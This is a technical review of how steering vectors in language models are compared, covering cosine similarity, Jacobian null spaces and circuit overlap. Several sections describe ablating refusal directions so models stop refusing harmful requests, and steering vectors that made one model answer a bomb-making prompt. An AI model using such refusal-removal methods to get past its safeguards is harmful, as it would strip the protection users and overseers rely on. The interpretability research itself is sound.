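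In practice, some of the similarity between directions comes from the prompts. Noël's directions all target the same concept and use the same task text, but those with no framing in common had an implied cosine of only 0.27. Directions with the same framings but from separate halves of the tasks had a cosine of 0.9995. Braun compared seven prompt formats in Llama 2. Steering vectors from the same datasets had cosines of 0.07 to 0.86 across formats, but above 0.99 when Braun resampled a few hundred examples within one format.

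Token position is one likely reason for the differences. Some of Braun's prompts already contained the answer letter, so the recorded activations came from the point where the model predicts what follows the letter. The others stopped before the answer, where the model predicts the letter itself. Even so, datasets that were easy to steer with vectors from one format tended to be easy to steer with vectors from the others. The agreement was much weaker for individual questions, and sometimes negative, so similar average effects don't show that the vectors work in the same way. The extraction method matters too. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports cosines of −0.54 to +0.32 between vectors that two methods produced for the same trait, although the vectors mostly had equivalent effects on behaviour.

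Several of these problems appear together in Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue that pointed to a wrong answer, and counted the written reasoning as faithful if it mentioned the cue. The four cues were an opinion from a Stanford professor, a block of metadata, a hint about how to exploit the grader and an unethical insider tip. Each steering vector was the difference in average activations between responses that mentioned the cue and responses that did not. They compared cues on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and used the professor cue to compare GPQA with two broader benchmarks, MMLU and BBH. The cosines for Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters were:

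| Vectors compared | Cosine | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA and MMLU, professor cue | 0.78 | 15 and 10 |
| GPQA and BBH, professor cue | 0.15 | 15 and 3 |
| MMLU and BBH, professor cue | 0.04 | 10 and 3 |
| Professor and insider tip, on GPQA | 0.82 | 15 and 41 |
| Professor and metadata, on GPQA | 0.65 | 15 and 12 |
| Metadata and insider tip, on GPQA | 0.49 | 12 and 41 |
| Grader hint and each other cue, on GPQA | −0.20 to −0.13 | 7 and 12–41 |

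The GPQA and MMLU vectors resemble each other but not the BBH vector, which may reflect the layers they came from rather than a difference in how the model acknowledges cues. Nguyen and colleagues chose the layer separately for each setting, and they acknowledge that this confounds layer with dataset. The two vectors that match no others, BBH and the grader hint, come from the earliest layers. The BBH vector also made the model mention the cue more often on MMLU, so the low cosine did not rule out a similar effect on behaviour.

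When the cue vectors were rebuilt at a common layer, their average cosine was 0.88, and the grader hint's cosines with the other cues now ranged from 0.87 to 0.94. But the rebuilt vectors came from templated responses instead of the model's own reasoning, so the higher cosines could come from the common layer, the common templates or both.

### What each remedy removes

Using disjoint prompts for the two behaviours removes shared sampling noise and anything tied to particular prompts, such as a speaker's voice. It doesn't remove what all the prompts have in common. In Noël's experiment, a single task was enough to recover a framing's direction with a cosine of 0.9925, so splitting the tasks between two directions would barely reduce the effect of the framing.

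Separate baselines work in a similar way. Using two samples of the same kind of neutral prompt removes the shared noise, but any peculiarity of that kind of prompt stays in both directions. Removing that too requires different kinds of baseline prompt, such as Noël's ordinary-use framings. But each direction then contains the peculiarities of its own baseline, which can hide a real overlap.

A factorial design varies the two behaviours independently. It needs four sets of examples: both behaviours present, only A, only B, and neither. If m₁₁, m₁₀, m₀₁ and m₀₀ are their average activations, in that order, the directions are

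d_A = ½[(m₁₁ − m₀₁) + (m₁₀ − m₀₀)]

d_B = ½[(m₁₁ − m₁₀) + (m₀₁ − m₀₀)]

Each difference inside the brackets compares examples that match on the other behaviour, so that behaviour's average effect cancels. The design also avoids the baseline artefact if all four averages are equally noisy. Both directions use all four, but two enter d_A and d_B with the same sign and two with opposite signs, so their noise contributions to the expected dot product cancel. The simpler contrast m₁₁ − m₀₀ equals d_A + d_B, so it doesn't separate the two behaviours.

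Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, used this design to separate whether an answer is correct from whether the model judges its own answer to be correct. The two usually agree, so an ordinary correctness direction could reflect either. Lu tested such directions on cases where they disagree, in four models, transferring each direction from mathematics to film questions or the reverse. In all eight transfers, wrong answers that the model judged correct tended to score higher than correct answers that it judged wrong, with a 57% to 87% chance of this in a random pair. This suggests that the directions largely tracked the model's judgement, even though they were built only from correctness labels.

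Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested evaluation prompts and ordinary user requests in both benchmark-style and casual formats. A probe trained in the usual way, to distinguish benchmark questions from casual user requests, classified 94.5% of user requests as evaluations when they were rewritten in a benchmark format. Training on all four combinations reduced this to 7.2%. But the casual evaluation prompts all came from one dialogue dataset, so the second probe may partly have learned to recognise that dataset.

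Factorial data are harder to collect, because each behaviour has to occur without the other. Vennemeyer and colleagues collected such data for sycophancy by labelling agreement, correctness and praise separately. Balancing the four sets removes the other behaviour's average effect in the data at hand, but not necessarily in other data. Lu's factorial direction for self-judgement kept its meaning in all eight transfers, but the one for correctness still tended to rank the conflicting answers in the wrong order in every transfer.

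Held-out datasets remove nuisances specific to one dataset. A researcher can estimate A on one dataset and B on another, then compare the cosine between them with the cosine between two estimates of A, one from each dataset. Kuli did the equivalent with speakers. But this doesn't remove a nuisance that appears in every dataset. Lu's correctness directions, for example, followed self-judgement and still transferred to new subjects.

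Label permutation shows how large a cosine the shared data and noise could produce by themselves. If the researcher shuffles the labels A, B and neutral together, with equal groups and a common baseline, the cosines centre on about 0.5, which is the baseline for judging the observed cosine. Permutation can't detect a nuisance variable that is correlated with the labels, because shuffling removes its effect along with the behaviour's. Lu's results fell outside the range for shuffled labels and for random directions in all 16 comparisons. This shows that the labels carried information, but not which of the two correlated properties the directions had picked up.

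## How can orthogonal directions produce the same behaviour?

Even after a researcher controls for the prompts, two directions with a cosine of 0 can have the same effect on later layers, because those layers read the residual stream through their own weights. For example, suppose the stream has two dimensions and a unit in a later layer reads it along (1, 1)/√2. Steering by α along either (1, 0) or (0, 1) raises the unit's input by α/√2, or about 0.71α. If a behaviour depends only on this unit, both directions change it in the same way.

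Nearly parallel directions can also produce different behaviour. The directions (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine of 0.98, but a unit that depends only on the second entry responds to them in opposite ways.

### What the later layers respond to

The same reasoning works for a whole network. Let h be the stream at the layer where we steer, and f(h) the activations at some later layer. For a small step δ,

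f(h + δ) ≈ f(h) + Jδ

where J is the Jacobian, whose entries give the rate at which each later activation changes with each entry of h. To first order, steering along v and along w does the same thing when Jv and Jw point the same way, whatever the angle between v and w. (The cosine between Jv and Jw is the generalised cosine with M = JᵀJ.)

If the two effects are equal, so that Jv = Jw, then J(v − w) = 0. The difference v − w therefore lies in the null space of J, the set of directions with no first-order effect. Write v = p + q, where q is the part in the null space and p is perpendicular to it. Then w = p + q′ with the same p, and

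v·w = |p|² + q·q′

The two directions are orthogonal when q·q′ = −|p|², because the dot product of their ineffective parts then cancels the dot product of their effective parts. If v and w are equally long, at least half of each one's squared length must come from its ineffective part. The share is exactly half in the two-dimensional example, where p is (½, ½) and the ineffective parts are (½, −½) and (−½, ½).

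Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, extend this account to the model's predictions. They measure the effect of a step by KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a small step δ, the divergence between the next-word distributions before and after steering is about

½ δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀHJ

Here J is the Jacobian from the steered layer to the final state of the stream, and H is the covariance of the word vectors under the model's current prediction. When the model assigns substantial probability to only a few words, H has most of its weight in a few directions, so many steps barely change the prediction. Some directions have no effect on the prediction to second order, and the rest differ greatly in how much they change it.

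Two directions can still match on a target behaviour and differ in their other effects. Suppose a linear score at the final layer, with weights β, measures the behaviour. Its gradient at the steered layer is g = Jᵀβ, and any step δ with g·δ = ρ changes the score by ρ to first order. This condition leaves d − 1 of the step's d dimensions free. *FishBack* uses this freedom to pick the step that disturbs the prediction least, which generally does not lie along g. It tests this on three changes of verb form, such as "run" to "runs". For the same target change, steering along g disturbed the predictions for unrelated words more than FishBack's step did, by a median factor of 1.3 in GPT-2 Small, 1.8 in Llama 3 8B and 2.5 in Qwen3 8B. So whether two directions "do the same thing" depends on how much of the output the researcher measures.

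The Jacobian also changes from prompt to prompt, and it describes only the effects of small steps. Most models rescale the stream to a standard length before each attention and MLP computation. If the stream has length 10 and we add an orthogonal vector of length 20, its length becomes 22.4, and after rescaling, its original contents are only 45% as strong as they would be without the added vector. A long enough vector will therefore alter behaviour even if every later weight matrix maps it to zero.

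### Convergence in trained models

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) found that steering directions that were nearly orthogonal at one layer led to similar shifts in the final layer's activations. They used reinforcement learning to separately train steering vectors at different layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, each of which raises accuracy on maths problems. Steering with the layer-13 vector shifts the activations at every later layer. At layer 20, this shift had an average cosine of only 0.09 with the vector trained at that layer. But by the final layer, the average shifts from any two vectors had a cosine of at least 0.75, except for the vector trained at the final layer itself.

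*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) found a related pattern in steering vectors for sycophancy. It trained vectors to imitate the effect of a prompt, either at one layer alone or at all layers jointly. At the same layer of Llama 3.2 3B, the two kinds of vector were nearly orthogonal. The paper explains that a single-layer vector has to produce the whole effect, whereas jointly trained vectors can share it and are each shaped by gradients from later layers. The low cosine similarity therefore doesn't show that the model has two separate ways of being sycophantic. The two vectors aren't clearly equivalent either, because the jointly trained one was trained to work in combination with the vectors at other layers.

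### More than 800 directions for writing code

One example is a 2024 experiment on Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small chat model with a 2,048-dimensional residual stream. The researcher began with a vector at layer 8 that made the model answer in Python, even when the prompt asked how to build a bomb. An unsupervised search had found it by looking for a vector of length 7 that changed the layer-16 activations as much as possible.

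The researcher then trained a new vector to reproduce the original's effect on the bomb prompt, using the layer-16 activations averaged over token positions as the target. After every training step, the researcher removed the new vector's components along the original vector and all the vectors found so far. Repeating this process gave 1,558 mutually orthogonal vectors before the lengths of new vectors shrank towards zero.

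Roughly the first 800 vectors made the model write code, mostly in Python, including on other prompts. Vectors in the late 800s did so less reliably. Past about the 1,030th, most vectors produced refusals or answers to the harmful request, and past the 1,300th, mostly refusals. This count comes from reading the outputs, but the KL divergence from the next-word prediction under the original vector also stayed close to zero for about the first 700. The new vectors had a length of about 20, compared with 7 for the original. When the researcher shortened some of them to 7, the model refused as it normally would.

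One possible explanation is that a single direction g matters for writing code, and every vector has a small component along it. Bessel's inequality limits how large that component can be. For any orthogonal unit vectors u₁, …, u_m and any unit vector g,

(u₁·g)² + … + (u_m·g)² ≤ 1

If all m components equal c, then mc² ≤ 1, so c is at most 1/√m. For 800 vectors the limit is about 0.035. In the online discussion of the result, one reader first suggested components of about 0.3, which would allow only 11 orthogonal vectors. Another derived a limit of 0.05 for 800 vectors. This is √2 times too large because the derivation expands the square of a sum and counts the dot product of each pair once instead of twice. Correcting this gives the same limit as Bessel's inequality.

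A cosine of 0.035 with g is small, but it could plausibly explain the behaviour. A vector of length 20 would then have a component of about 0.7 along g, and the original, with length 7, would match that if its cosine with g were 0.10. An unsupervised search could easily produce such an indirect vector. But about one in twenty random directions would have a cosine with g above 0.035, because in 2,048 dimensions the standard deviation is 0.022. If the component along g were all that mattered, one in twenty random vectors of length 20 should make the model write code, which seems unlikely.

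A better test is to average the vectors. If the effect is linear and every vector produces the same change y, their average must also produce y, because J applied to an average is the average of the separate effects. But the average of the first 20 vectors produced an ordinary refusal, and the average of the first three produced an answer to the harmful request instead of code. The average of n orthogonal vectors of length 20 has length 20/√n, which is about 4.5 for 20 vectors. When the researcher multiplied the averages by √n to restore the length, the rescaled vectors produced code. So the vectors' length matters in a way that a purely linear account can't explain.

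One response that would fit is quadratic, depending on the squared length of the stream's component within a large subspace. Any vector of length 20 in that subspace would then have the same effect. The plain average of 20 vectors would have a twentieth of that effect, and the rescaled average would have all of it. This is only a sketch, since it doesn't explain why the original vector worked at length 7. The rescaled averages were also less reliable for other behaviours; for example, averages of vectors that made the model produce science problems sometimes made it answer the harmful request instead.

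The researcher also suggested that the model might hold many redundant representations of a concept as common as code, which would predict fewer vectors for rarer concepts. The KL divergences at first seemed to support this, but after reading more outputs, the researcher also found about 800 vectors for speaking as an alien species and for science problems. The number of vectors therefore seems to depend more on the network or the search than on the concept.

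Alternatively, the vectors might push the model into states that never arise in ordinary use. Their length supports this, although they also worked on other prompts, which counts somewhat against it. A direct test would be to have the model write code normally and check whether any of the vectors appear strongly in its residual stream. The researcher proposed this test but did not run it.

Another reader examined what happens between layers 8 and 16 by steering with the code vectors on an unrelated prompt, "How do I feed the cat?" The layer-16 activations had high cosines with those produced by the first vector. The cosines were lower for the last vectors, which were also worse at producing code, and lower still for random vectors. The effects of orthogonal vectors had become nearly collinear within eight layers. The training procedure aimed for this on the bomb prompt, so the new finding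 is that it carried over to a different prompt. The reader attributed the convergence to the nonlinearity of the layers, but a linear map with a null space could also produce it. The evidence for nonlinearity comes instead from the averages.

### Can behaviour identify a steering vector?

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, generalise the null-space argument. If v₀ is in the null space of J, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v and v + v₀ have the same first-order effect on the model's word scores. The same holds for any multiple of v₀, so infinitely many vectors share this effect. We can't tell from behaviour alone which of them, if any, corresponds to the model's own representation of a trait such as formality. Testing more prompts helps only if it shrinks the set of directions that have no effect on any prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath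 suggest that further requirements, such as sparsity or consistent effects across contexts, could single out one vector.

The algebra is correct, but how much it matters depends on the size of the null space. They give J a rank of 57 out of 4,096 dimensions for Llama 3.1 8B, and 139 out of 2,048 for Qwen2.5 3B, which would leave 99% and 93% of the dimensions without effect. But they estimated these ranks from how activations varied across 200 prompts, not from J. With one activation vector per prompt, the activations can vary along at most 199 axes in any model. The axes along which activations vary also may not be the ones that later layers respond to.

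Their main experiment steered these models towards formality, politeness or humour with either the extracted vector v or v plus a random vector orthogonal to it. Word-based scores for the trait barely differed between the two. The average Cohen's d (the difference between two means in units of standard deviation) was 0.08 for Qwen and 0.10 for Llama, where 0.2 is conventionally considered a small effect.

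The perturbation may have been too small to reveal a difference. Adding an orthogonal vector of length a to v gives a total length of √(|v|² + a²), and Venkatesh and Kurapath chose a so that this stayed close to |v|. If they allowed the length to grow by 1%, a could be only 14% of |v|, and the cosine between the original and perturbed steering vectors would be 0.99. Adding a random unit vector changes the direction of v less as v gets longer, and when |v| is 10, the cosine is 0.995.

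Even a large random perturbation would be a weak test of whether J has a null space. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with the gradient of any particular score. If v has a cosine of 0.3 with that gradient, adding a random vector as long as v changes the effect on the score by only about 5%, even if J has no null space. Similar scores also don't mean the outputs are equivalent. In a later version of the paper, *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, orthogonal vectors as long as v moved the raw word scores about as much as v did. That is hard to reconcile with a null space that fills more than 90% of the dimensions.

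Another result suggests the steering may not have worked. When Venkatesh and Kurapath steered with the random orthogonal vector alone, the trait scores were 96% to 101% of those with v. They read this as equal effectiveness. But if random vectors lie mostly in the null space, they should have almost no effect. The simplest explanation is that neither vector changed the scores much, so all the outputs scored about the same as unsteered text. The scores for individual prompts under v and under the perturbed vector also correlated at only 0.02 to 0.41, although the researchers had expected high correlations.

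In that later version, sentiment vectors from two extraction methods had a cosine of −0.54, with an effect size of only 0.19. The minus sign is arbitrary because one of the methods takes a principal component. If p is the axis of greatest variation, so is −p, and the software may return either one. The cosine could just as well have been +0.54, with 29% of each vector's squared length lying along the other, so this result doesn't show that nearly opposed directions have the same effect.

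The arbitrary sign makes the matching scores more puzzling, because reversing a vector that works should make the text more negative instead of more positive. The comparison lacks an unsteered baseline, so we can't tell whether both vectors changed the sentiment or neither did. To establish that two vectors are equivalent, a researcher would need to show that each moves the behaviour well away from its unsteered level, and that any difference between their effects is small compared with that movement.

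Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) come closer to this standard in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, which studies refusal in the same two models. They extracted refusal directions from the differences between 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, using the mean difference, the first principal component and the first singular vector. They then tested whether adding each direction made the models refuse harmless requests and whether ablating it stopped them from refusing harmful ones, counting only coherent answers as successes. All three directions gave good control in Qwen, and all but the principal component did in Llama.

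These directions may be similar. The singular vector comes from differences whose mean has not been subtracted, so it will be close to the mean difference if most of them point roughly the same way. The principal component comes from the variation around the mean, so it is more likely to be a distinct direction. That makes its success in Qwen the most interesting of these results. Its failure in Llama shows that not every direction extracted from the same data will work.

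### Orthogonal vectors for reasoning

Orthogonal substitutes can also fail. Sinii and colleagues tested whether their reasoning vectors had equivalents like those found for code. The vectors at layers 14 and 15 had raised average accuracy on six maths benchmarks from 14% to 40% and 39% respectively, close to the 44% from fine-tuning the whole model. At each layer, they trained two more vectors, orthogonal to the original and to each other. Neither matched the original, and accuracy fell with each additional vector.

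The different outcomes for code and reasoning are compatible. If the original vector is already close to the most useful direction g, Bessel's inequality limits how closely the other orthogonal vectors can align with g. If the original has a cosine of 0.9 with g, a second vector can have a cosine of at most √(1 − 0.81), or 0.44. If the second reaches 0.4, the third can reach at most 0.17. Reinforcement learning optimised the reasoning vectors for accuracy, so they may well have been close to g, whereas the unsupervised search for the code vector had no such target.

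The tasks also differ in how much disturbance they tolerate. A vector can make up for a small useful component by being longer, but then its other components grow too. A model can still produce something that looks like Python despite this disturbance, while solving a competition problem requires many correct steps in a row. Because two training runs at each layer failed to find equally good orthogonal vectors, we can't assume that such vectors exist for every behaviour, though they may still exist here.

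Sinii and colleagues take this result, together with the low cosines between layers, as evidence that vectors at different layers rely on different mechanisms. The orthogonality test supports this only weakly, because it compares vectors within one layer. Their evidence is stronger for the last layer, where a vector with a different direction produced a similar improvement in a different way. That vector mainly made the model begin its answer with the word "To", and adding "To" to the prompt gave about three-quarters of the vector's gain in accuracy. The shift the vector caused in the final activations had a cosine of only about 0.21 with the shifts from earlier layers.

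### What orthogonality rules out

If directions v and w are orthogonal at the layer where they are measured, steering along v or ablating it leaves the component along w unchanged at that layer. A later unit that reads the stream exactly along w will not respond directly to a step along v. This rules out the simplest shared mechanism, in which both behaviours use the same direction at that layer.

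Orthogonal directions can still have a common effect in later layers. Many units respond to mixtures of directions. For example, a unit that reads along (1, 1)/√2 responds equally to equal steps along either axis. The layers in between can also turn orthogonal steps into nearly parallel ones. The three refusal vectors that Cheng and colleagues built had low cosine similarities but acted through largely the same circuit.

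Two directions that have the same effect when added may have different effects when ablated, because ablation removes only what the stream already contains along each direction. Suppose the stream is (3, 4) and the unit again reads along (1, 1)/√2, so its input is 4.9. Ablating (1, 0) reduces this to 2.8, and ablating (0, 1) reduces it to 2.1. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found a difference of this kind. Steering along any of its 11 refusal directions produced nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones, but ablation showed that several refusal components remained.

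The same behaviour can also have separate causes. When Wang, Miehling and colleagues instructed the models to refuse every request, ablating the directions that control refusal of harmful requests did little to stop the models from refusing harmless ones. So a steering vector that produces refusals may not act on whatever caused a particular refusal.

For two different behaviours, a cosine of 0 is therefore weak evidence against a shared mechanism. It is more informative to compare Jv with Jw, or to compare the actual shifts that steering causes at several later layers, over many prompts and with random vectors of the same length as a baseline. If the shifts stay nearly orthogonal all the way to the output, it is harder to argue that the behaviours share a mechanism downstream of the steered layer. If the shifts converge, the behaviours may share a mechanism, but the shifts could also converge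 only because the outputs overlap, for example when both vectors make the model start its answer with the same word.

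## How can shared processing be tested inside the network?

Two steering vectors whose effects converge by the final layer may act through the same parts of the network, or through different parts whose effects converge only at the output. To tell which, researchers have to intervene between the steered layer and the output. They can trace the connections that transmit each vector's effect, remove one direction and check whether the other still has its effect, or apply two directions in both orders and compare the results.

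### Tracing the route of a steering vector

Because the residual stream is a sum of earlier outputs, a researcher can change what one part of the network receives from one earlier part without changing its other inputs. Each pairing of an earlier output with a later input is a connection. To find the connections that matter for a task, researchers usually compare two prompts that call for different next words, such as "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet". Cheng and colleagues adapted this method to steering by comparing the model's activations on the same prompt with and without the steering vector.

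They measured the effect on the next word as

m = (logit of the steered model's choice) − (logit of the unsteered model's choice)

A logit is the score a model gives a word before it turns the scores into probabilities. A connection matters if m rises when that connection alone takes its steered value. Testing connections one at a time would be slow, because Qwen 3 8B has 195,865 of them from the steered layer onwards. Cheng and colleagues instead used a gradient approximation from *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), in which the connection from part u to part v has the score

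(u_steered − u_unsteered) · g_v

Here g_v is the gradient of m with respect to v's input, averaged over ten steering strengths up to full strength. If steering changes u's output by (2, −1) and the average gradient is (0.3, 0.1), the score is 0.5.

A refusal runs to many words, so they scored the connections at every position in a response where the steered and unsteered models preferred different next tokens. They averaged these scores over responses to both harmful and harmless prompts. To build a circuit of a given size, they took the highest-scoring connections, dropped any that didn't lie on a path from the steered layer to the output, and added more until they reached that size. They then steered the model while holding every connection outside the circuit at its unsteered value, and computed

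faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_unsteered) / (m_steered − m_unsteered)

If m is −4 without steering, 6 with full steering and 4.5 when only the circuit responds to the steering, faithfulness is (4.5 − (−4)) / (6 − (−4)) = 8.5/10, or 0.85. Cheng and colleagues used this value as their threshold for a faithful circuit.

For the difference-in-means refusal vector, the smallest faithful circuits contained about 10% of the connections: 900 of 8,790 in Gemma 2 2B, 13,500 of 124,441 in Llama 3.2 3B and 16,100 of 195,865 in Qwen 3 8B. The connections outside the circuit had a faithfulness near zero on their own.

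The steering vector mostly changed the content that attention heads copy between positions, rather than which positions they attend to. Freezing the attention patterns at their unsteered values reduced steering's effectiveness by only 8.8% on average, while freezing the copied content reduced it by 64%.

### Using one vector's circuit for another

In Gemma and Llama, Cheng and colleagues also trained two refusal vectors by gradient descent. One makes the desired responses more likely, and the other widens the gap between desired and undesired responses. These are the vectors whose pairwise cosines, together with the difference in means, were only 0.10 to 0.42. For two circuits C₁ and C₂, the researchers defined overlap as

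|C₁ ∩ C₂| / min(|C₁|, |C₂|)

and found values of roughly 90% or more at every combination of circuit sizes they compared.

Two circuits can share connections without doing the same job, so the researchers also steered with one vector while letting only another vector's circuit respond. Every pairing preserved most of the steering effect, while random circuits twice the size recovered less than 10% of it.

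This is good evidence of a common route, but the vectors had several things in common from the start. They all target refusal and enter at the same layer, so their effects pass through the same later layers and end in similar words. The two learned vectors were also partly trained to imitate the effect of the difference-in-means vector, because their training data included responses that the model gave while steered with it. Even the cosine of 0.10 is well above the naive chance level, so the vectors are more similar than the small numbers might suggest.

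The vectors can send different signals through a shared circuit, which an overlap figure does not capture because it only counts connections. Cheng and colleagues multiplied each vector by the weights through which an attention head copies information, then listed the words that the result promoted most. One head in Gemma turned all three vectors into words like "prohibition" and "forbidding". A head in a later layer produced words about harm for two of the vectors, but not for the one trained to make desired responses more likely.

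### How much overlap would unrelated behaviours have?

Dividing the number of shared connections by the size of the smaller circuit makes the overlap look larger than other measures would. Suppose one circuit has 300 connections and another has 1,200, close to the smallest and largest sizes compared in Gemma. If they share 270 connections, the overlap is 90%. The Jaccard index, which divides the shared connections by all the connections in either circuit, is only 270/1,230, or 0.22. For two circuits of equal size, a 90% overlap corresponds to a Jaccard index of 0.82, so the choice of formula matters less.

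Chance overlap is also higher than the size of the circuits suggests, because steering circuits favour certain kinds of connection. The 900 connections in Gemma's circuit include about 92 of the 100 that feed the final output and 392 of the 594 that feed MLPs, but only about 87 of the 6,072 that help determine where attention heads look. Two circuits with this composition, but otherwise random, would overlap by about 44%, compared with about 10% for two random sets that each contain 10% of all connections. The same calculation gives about 27% for Llama. An overlap of 90% is still far above these baselines, but they account only for the type of input each connection feeds, and other general features of the network could raise them further.

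This also makes the random circuits a weak comparison. A random set of 1,800 connections in Gemma would include only about 20 of the 100 that feed the output. It would probably fail to carry any behaviour, so its failure doesn't show that the refusal circuit is specific to refusal.

A better comparison would be the circuit of an unrelated steering vector, such as one for answering in French, applied at the same layer. Cheng and colleagues didn't include one, but other studies give some idea of what to expect. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared circuits made of whole attention heads and MLPs, rather than connections, for six tasks in five models. The tasks included addition and science questions. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* compared the connections in circuits for different tasks, and *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*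 compared the connections for variants of a single task. *CircuitSteer* (2026) used connections between SAE features and rebuilt circuits for the same behaviour from resampled prompts.

| Circuits compared | Unit | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal vectors, equal circuit sizes (Cheng and colleagues) | Connections | about 0.82 |
| Same behaviour, resampled prompts (*CircuitSteer*) | Connections between SAE features | 0.58 and 0.77 |
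| Variants of one task (*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*) | Connections | 0.30 to 0.66 |
| Different tasks (*Have Faith in Faithfulness*) | Connections | often 0.05 to 0.15 |
| Different tasks (Li and Subramani) | Heads and MLPs | 0.56 |
| Same task, two scoring methods (Li and Subramani) | Heads and MLPs | 0.23 |

The refusal circuits have much more similar connections than circuits for different tasks do, and more similar connections than circuits for variants of one task. That supports Cheng and colleagues' interpretation. But the comparison is uneven, because the refusal circuits all start from the same layer, while the task circuits start from different prompts and run through the whole network. Model size may also contribute to the similarity, since Cheng and colleagues compared circuits only in models with 2 and 3 billion parameters. *Judge Circuits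 Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which studies models that grade answers, found that the most important connections vary less between tasks in smaller models, and attributes this to smaller models having fewer equivalent routes.

Even unrelated tasks normally share many attention heads and MLPs, so such overlap is weak evidence that two behaviours share a mechanism. In Llama 3.2 3B, Li and Subramani found 17 components that appeared in the circuits for all six tasks: 14 MLPs and three attention heads. One of the heads mostly attended to the beginning-of-text token, which suggests a general-purpose role. Knocking out a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than knocking out another task's circuit.

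Smaller units have the opposite problem. When Li and Subramani built circuits from individual MLP neurons, unrelated tasks shared almost no neurons, and knocking out a task's own circuit lowered performance on it by 29.4 points more than knocking out another task's circuit. But the circuits also varied widely between examples of the same task. Neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of the circuit for a typical example, compared with 89% for circuits built from attention heads and whole MLPs. Low overlap between two neuron circuits could therefore reflect differences between examples as well as differences between behaviours.

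In the last row of the table, the circuits that two scoring methods found for the same task overlapped less than the circuits that one method found for different tasks. When both circuits come from the same method, part of their overlap may therefore come from that method's biases.

The similarity of two vectors can also exceed the similarity of their circuits. For sycophancy, *CircuitSteer* found a Jaccard index of only 0.58 between the circuits from two samples of prompts, but the steering vectors built from them had a cosine of 0.97. Each vector averages over many features, so replacing some features barely changes it. Cheng and colleagues found the reverse, with dissimilar vectors and similar circuits, so neither measure can replace the other.

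Exchanging circuits between tasks is a stronger test than counting what the circuits share, and the exchange can fail. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) built circuits for ten tasks in five models with the same scoring method. The circuit for calculating "2 * 1 + 3" was similar to the circuit for the same calculation in words, and each worked fairly well for the other's task. Circuits for arithmetic worked poorly for grammatical tasks such as subject–verb agreement, and vice versa. Circuits weren't interchangeable even between two tasks that both require parsing, one on arithmetic expressions and one on sentences.

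Circuit size affects this test too. When Kisako and colleagues gave every circuit the top 2.5% of connections, a circuit for spelling out an expression in words could also do some of the calculation. This transfer weakened when they used the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 0.85, probably because the larger circuit contained connections that spelling out didn't need. Cheng and colleagues used the smallest faithful circuits, so this problem is less likely to affect their exchange result.

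Tasks that share few connections aren't necessarily independent either. Kisako and colleagues sometimes saw more transfer between tasks than one would expect from the number of shared connections. A few important connections may support several tasks, but they count the same as any others when overlap is measured.

### Directions that leave each other unchanged

Circuit tracing follows the effects of adding a vector. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* instead removes one direction and measures how strongly the model still represents another. Write x_l for the residual stream at layer l, and x_l(−v) for the stream at that layer when v has been ablated throughout the network. Two directions r and v are representationally independent over a set of layers if, at every layer in the set,

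cos(x_l, r) = cos(x_l(−v), r) and cos(x_l, v) = cos(x_l(−r), v)

Orthogonality is a weaker condition, because it doesn't constrain what later layers write along r in response to the removal of v.

The researchers tested whether orthogonal directions are independent in this stricter sense by training a second direction that also controlled refusal but was orthogonal to the difference-in-means refusal direction. They tracked both directions at the last prompt token of 128 harmful instructions. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating either direction made the model represent the other less strongly in later layers, so the influence ran both ways, unlike in the toy model of harmfulness and refusal.

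The cosine in this definition can change even without any interaction, because it depends on the length of the stream. Removing the first component from (3, 4) gives (0, 4), and the cosine with the second axis rises from 0.8 to 1, although the component along that axis is still 4. This effect is small when the removed component is small. Removing one that is 10% of the stream's length raises the other cosine by only 0.5%. Because shortening the stream raises the cosine, it can't directly explain the fall the researchers saw.

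The size of the fall is harder to interpret because it isn't compared with the effect of removing another direction. Removing any direction along which the stream has a large component might disturb many others. A direction for an unrelated concept, along which the stream has a component of similar size, would be a better control than a random direction. A random direction is nearly orthogonal to the stream, so removing it would change almost nothing.

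The researchers next searched for directions that pass the stricter test. They again trained each one to control refusal, but penalized any change in the two cosines under ablation. The first such direction and the difference-in-means direction barely affected each other's representation. The researchers then found several more, each trained to be independent of all the earlier ones. All of them influenced refusal more than random vectors did, though the later ones had weaker effects.

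In Gemma 2 2B, removing several of these directions together reduced refusal more than removing one, with diminishing returns. Removing several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not reduce refusal more than removing one. The researchers concluded that the independent directions capture different aspects of refusal and that distinct mechanisms drive it.

The first conclusion is easier to defend than the second. The effects of the difference-in-means directions don't add up, which suggests that these directions are versions of one signal and that the independent directions carry something extra. But separate signals can still feed one mechanism. Suppose a single unit adds up the stream's components along three independent directions, 3 + 2 + 2 = 7, and the model refuses if the total exceeds a threshold that depends on the prompt. With thresholds of 1, 3 and 5, it refuses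 all three prompts. Removing the first direction lowers the total to 4, and the model refuses two. Removing the second as well lowers it to 2, and the model refuses one. The effects accumulate even though a single unit determines every refusal and removing one direction doesn't change the components along the others.

If fully separate mechanisms were each enough to cause a refusal, removing one would have no visible effect until all the others were gone. So the additive result fits separate inputs to a common mechanism at least as well as it fits separate mechanisms.

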